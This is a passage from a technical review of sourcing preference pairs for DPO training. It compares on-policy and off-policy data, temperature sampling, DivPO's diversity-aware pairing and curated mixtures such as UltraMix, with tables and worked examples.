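Samples from the current policy contain the mistakes it still makes, but they may rarely include a good answer to a hard prompt. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples have an 8% chance of including a correct solution, and 100 samples have a 63% chance. Older checkpoints may write more varied text, but the policy no longer makes many of their mistakes. Other models can produce answers that no checkpoint would, but some of the training is then on text that the policy would hardly ever write.

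*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs while keeping the algorithm and the number of pairs the same. The on-policy completions came from the starting model before training, and the off-policy ones were other models' answers, taken from public datasets. The same reward model labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two starting models and two sets of prompts.

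| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Off-policy | 27.9 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| On-policy | 27.3 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Half of each | 29.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

On-policy and off-policy pairs gave nearly the same overall results, and a mixture did better than either. The average gain of 6.03 points from mixing given in the abstract matches only the Tülu results; the average gain for Llama is about 3.0 points.

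Overall scores may conceal differences between tasks. For Llama, on-policy pairs led to scores 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi found that differences in response length didn't explain this. One possible reason is that the policy's own mistakes matter most on tasks with right or wrong answers, while responses from other models add more kinds of acceptable writing.

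The task differences may also be partly noise, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts. With 80 prompts in a category, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

Two other comparisons suggest that the best source depends on how good the policy already is. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B Instruct worked better than on-policy pairs for a Mistral base model, but on-policy pairs worked better for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which were already instruction-tuned. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every method did better with on-policy pairs, but the reward model that selected those pairs favoured long answers, which made the models wordier.

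The best mix of on-policy and off-policy data is also unsettled. Li and Khashabi got their best results with equal shares, whereas Pan and colleagues saw no further gain beyond 10% on-policy data. However, Pan and colleagues used the policy's outputs only as rejected completions, while Li and Khashabi let both completions in a pair come from the policy.

### Variety from a higher temperature

An easy way to get more varied completions from one model is to raise the *sampling temperature* $\tau$, which replaces each token probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature also makes bad tokens more likely. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1% to 1% at each step, the share of 300-token completions with at least one such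 token rises from 26% to 95%.

Li and Khashabi sampled four completions per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and paired the best with the worst. In another version, they asked the model for an answer unlike its earlier ones.

| Source of pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eight other tests | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.9 | 60.2 | −9.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8 | 59.4 | −10.6 |
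| Temperature 3 | 26.2 | 58.8 | −10.8 |
| Request for a different answer | 21.4 | 58.3 | −10.8 |
| Half on-policy, half off-policy | 29.4 | 63.1 | −3.4 |

Neither method of increasing variety helped. Li and Khashabi conclude that variety helps little when it comes from worse completions. But quality and variety changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of variety.

The success of the mixed data is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its completions came from more models but also had much higher reward-model scores. When Li and Khashabi kept only part of the off-policy data, selecting the pairs with the best completions usually worked better than selecting those with the largest gap or the least similar texts. The benefit of mixing may therefore come largely from better answers, as Pan and colleagues would expect.

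### Why repeated training narrows outputs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on a reward reduces variety. If reward is the only objective, a model can maximize it by always writing the same top-scoring completion, even when others score equally well. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this effect.

Refreshing the reference model weakens the limit, as in SPIN. If each of $t$ rounds reaches the best policy from the derivation of DPO, with the previous policy as its reference, the result is

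$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the same as one round with a penalty $t$ times weaker. Suppose the starting model writes two completions equally often, their rewards are 0.1 apart, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The next table shows how quickly the policy shifts toward the higher-reward one, and how often two samples for a new pair would differ.

| Rounds | Share of the better completion | Two samples from the policy differ | One from the policy and one from the starting model differ |
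|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 50% |

After five rounds, nearly every pair from the refreshed policy contains the same completion twice. In practice, training rounds stop well before their optimum, so diversity should fall more slowly. If the starting model remained the reference throughout, the better completion's share would stay at 73% no matter how many rounds followed.

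The last column shows how an old checkpoint can keep the two completions different, but most of the resulting pairs would teach the policy something it has already learned. That may be one reason TPAW gained so little from its older checkpoints, though its results measured accuracy rather than variety.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured narrowing with a single prompt that asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person and give a first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. The chosen completions for DPO were valid JSON and the rejected ones weren't, so this criterion didn't favor any name or city. In the offline version, all the pairs came from the starting model. In the online version, the current policy wrote new completions at every training step.

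Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid answers. Averaged over names, cities and occupations, this ratio was 24.1% for the starting model, 20.4% after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO. They attribute the larger drop after online DPO to feedback, because a model whose outputs become less varied also produces less varied training data.

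The starting model's percentage of distinct first names isn't directly comparable with the other two, because only 45.5% of its answers were valid. Converting the percentages back into counts gives about 1,390 distinct names in 4,551 valid answers for the starting model, 2,280 in 9,925 after offline DPO and 1,160 in 9,999 after online DPO. Offline DPO may not have narrowed the model's range of names at all, but online DPO clearly did, since the model gave fewer distinct names in more than twice as many valid answers.

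The online version is an extreme case because it refreshes the copy at every step. The experiment compares only finished models, so it doesn't show how variety changes from round to round. Training on one prompt may also exaggerate the effect, because every update involves the same small set of answers.

### Choosing unusual good completions

Lanchantin and colleagues' own method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), keeps the DPO loss and changes how completions are paired:

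1. The policy writes several completions for a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The program sets a threshold $\rho$, a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Completions within $\rho$ of the highest score form the good group, and those within $\rho$ of the lowest form the poor group.
4. The most unusual completion in the good group becomes the chosen one.
5. The most common completion in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

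Suppose a policy has written these five completions and $\rho$ is 30%:

| Completion | Score | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% |
| B | 9 | 1% |
| C | 5 | 3% |
| D | 2 | 15% |
| E | 0 | 2% |

The good group is A and B, and the poor group is D and E. Pairing the best with the worst would produce the pair A over E, which reinforces an answer the policy already gives often. DivPO produces the pair B over D, which encourages a rare good answer and discourages a common bad one. The difference in score between the paired answers shrinks from 10 to 7. With $\rho = 0$, DivPO is the same as pairing the best with the worst, and with $\rho = 50\%$ every completion belongs to one of the two groups.

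A completion can count as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, it contains words rare among the other completions, or another language model picks it out as different. In the invented-person task, all valid answers had the same reward, so both groups contained every valid answer. Lanchantin and colleagues also added pairs of valid and invalid answers to preserve the format.

Online DivPO based on word frequency raised the average share of distinct values to 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for online DPO. The "45.6%" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. Quality didn't suffer by the available measures. Answers were valid 99.8% of the time, and the average score from ArmoRM, a separate reward model, was 0.141, compared with 0.139 for online DPO.

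In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on ArmoRM. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 distinct words, while DivPO's contained 58. The word "witness" appeared 11 times in DPO's lists. Accounting for word frequency widens the gap, with an effective number of about 22 words for DPO and 50 for DivPO. Both models had the same average ArmoRM score for this title.

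DivPO's lists also scored 39.6% higher than the starting model's. Some of that gain may come from following the format more often, because Lanchantin and colleagues gave a score of zero to any answer that did not have exactly five words.

They then gave the word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each.

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
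|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Some DivPO settings recovered part of the variety that DPO had lost and still scored above the starting model. The only settings that produced more varied stories than the starting model scored slightly below it.

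In both story tasks, ArmoRM selected the training completions and also scored the results. DivPO may be especially sensitive to a reward model's mistakes because it picks high-scoring completions that are unlike the rest, and some of these may score highly only because the reward model misjudged them. Human ratings of the stories would be a better test of whether the extra variety is worth having.

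### An audit of public datasets

Djuhera and colleagues examined five public preference datasets. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a reward model called FsfairX to score both completions in each pair. They also trained the same models on each dataset and compared average scores on 14 benchmarks. The table also shows the effective number of task categories, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the paper's shares for 12 categories.

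| Dataset | Approximate size | Effective task categories | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 6.0 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 5.9 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 6.1 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 1.0 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

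In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, FsfairX gave the rejected completion the higher score in 20% to 30% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of these labels are arbitrary choices between nearly identical answers. In some UltraFeedback pairs, for instance, GPT-4 gave both answers the same score.

Reward models make mistakes too, so this doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, they would disagree on 25.5% of pairs, and the reward model would be wrong in half of those cases. FsfairX isn't an independent check, since its training data included UltraFeedback, which also supplied some of TuluDPO. A second reward model gave a similar distribution of score differences on the two datasets where Djuhera and colleagues tried it, but the two models could share a bias.

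Their curated mixture, UltraMix, draws on all five datasets. For the first version, they kept pairs with well-written prompts whose chosen completion scored higher than the rejected one and fairly high for its dataset. They also removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs. Llama averaged 54.16 with this version, only slightly above its 53.96 with TuluDPO. Adding 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code, raised the average to 55.36, and another 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.04.

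The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, yet all eight models in the study had their highest average score when trained on it, 1.1 to 2.5 points above their average with TuluDPO. The gains include tests with definite answers, so they reflect more than a change to a style that reward models score highly. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 76.8% with TuluDPO to 82.7%.

Greater breadth across these task categories probably isn't the reason. Djuhera and colleagues say UltraMix improves task diversity, but its effective number of categories is slightly lower than TuluDPO's. About 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO, so it is mostly a filtered version of that dataset.

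The last step in building the dataset is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's breakdown by source, the final version has about 9,000 fewer UltraFeedback pairs and about 12,000 more TuluDPO pairs than the previous version. Llama's extra 0.7 points may therefore not come from adding 3,000 pairs on neglected tasks.

The evidence is better for removing pairs that the reward model contradicts. Without that filter, the curated mixture did worse than TuluDPO. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only the pairs whose chosen completion scored higher than the rejected one raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with large score differences lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. But filtering out contradicted pairs also removes correctly labeled pairs that the reward model misjudges, and those pairs could keep a policy from learning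 the reward model's biases.
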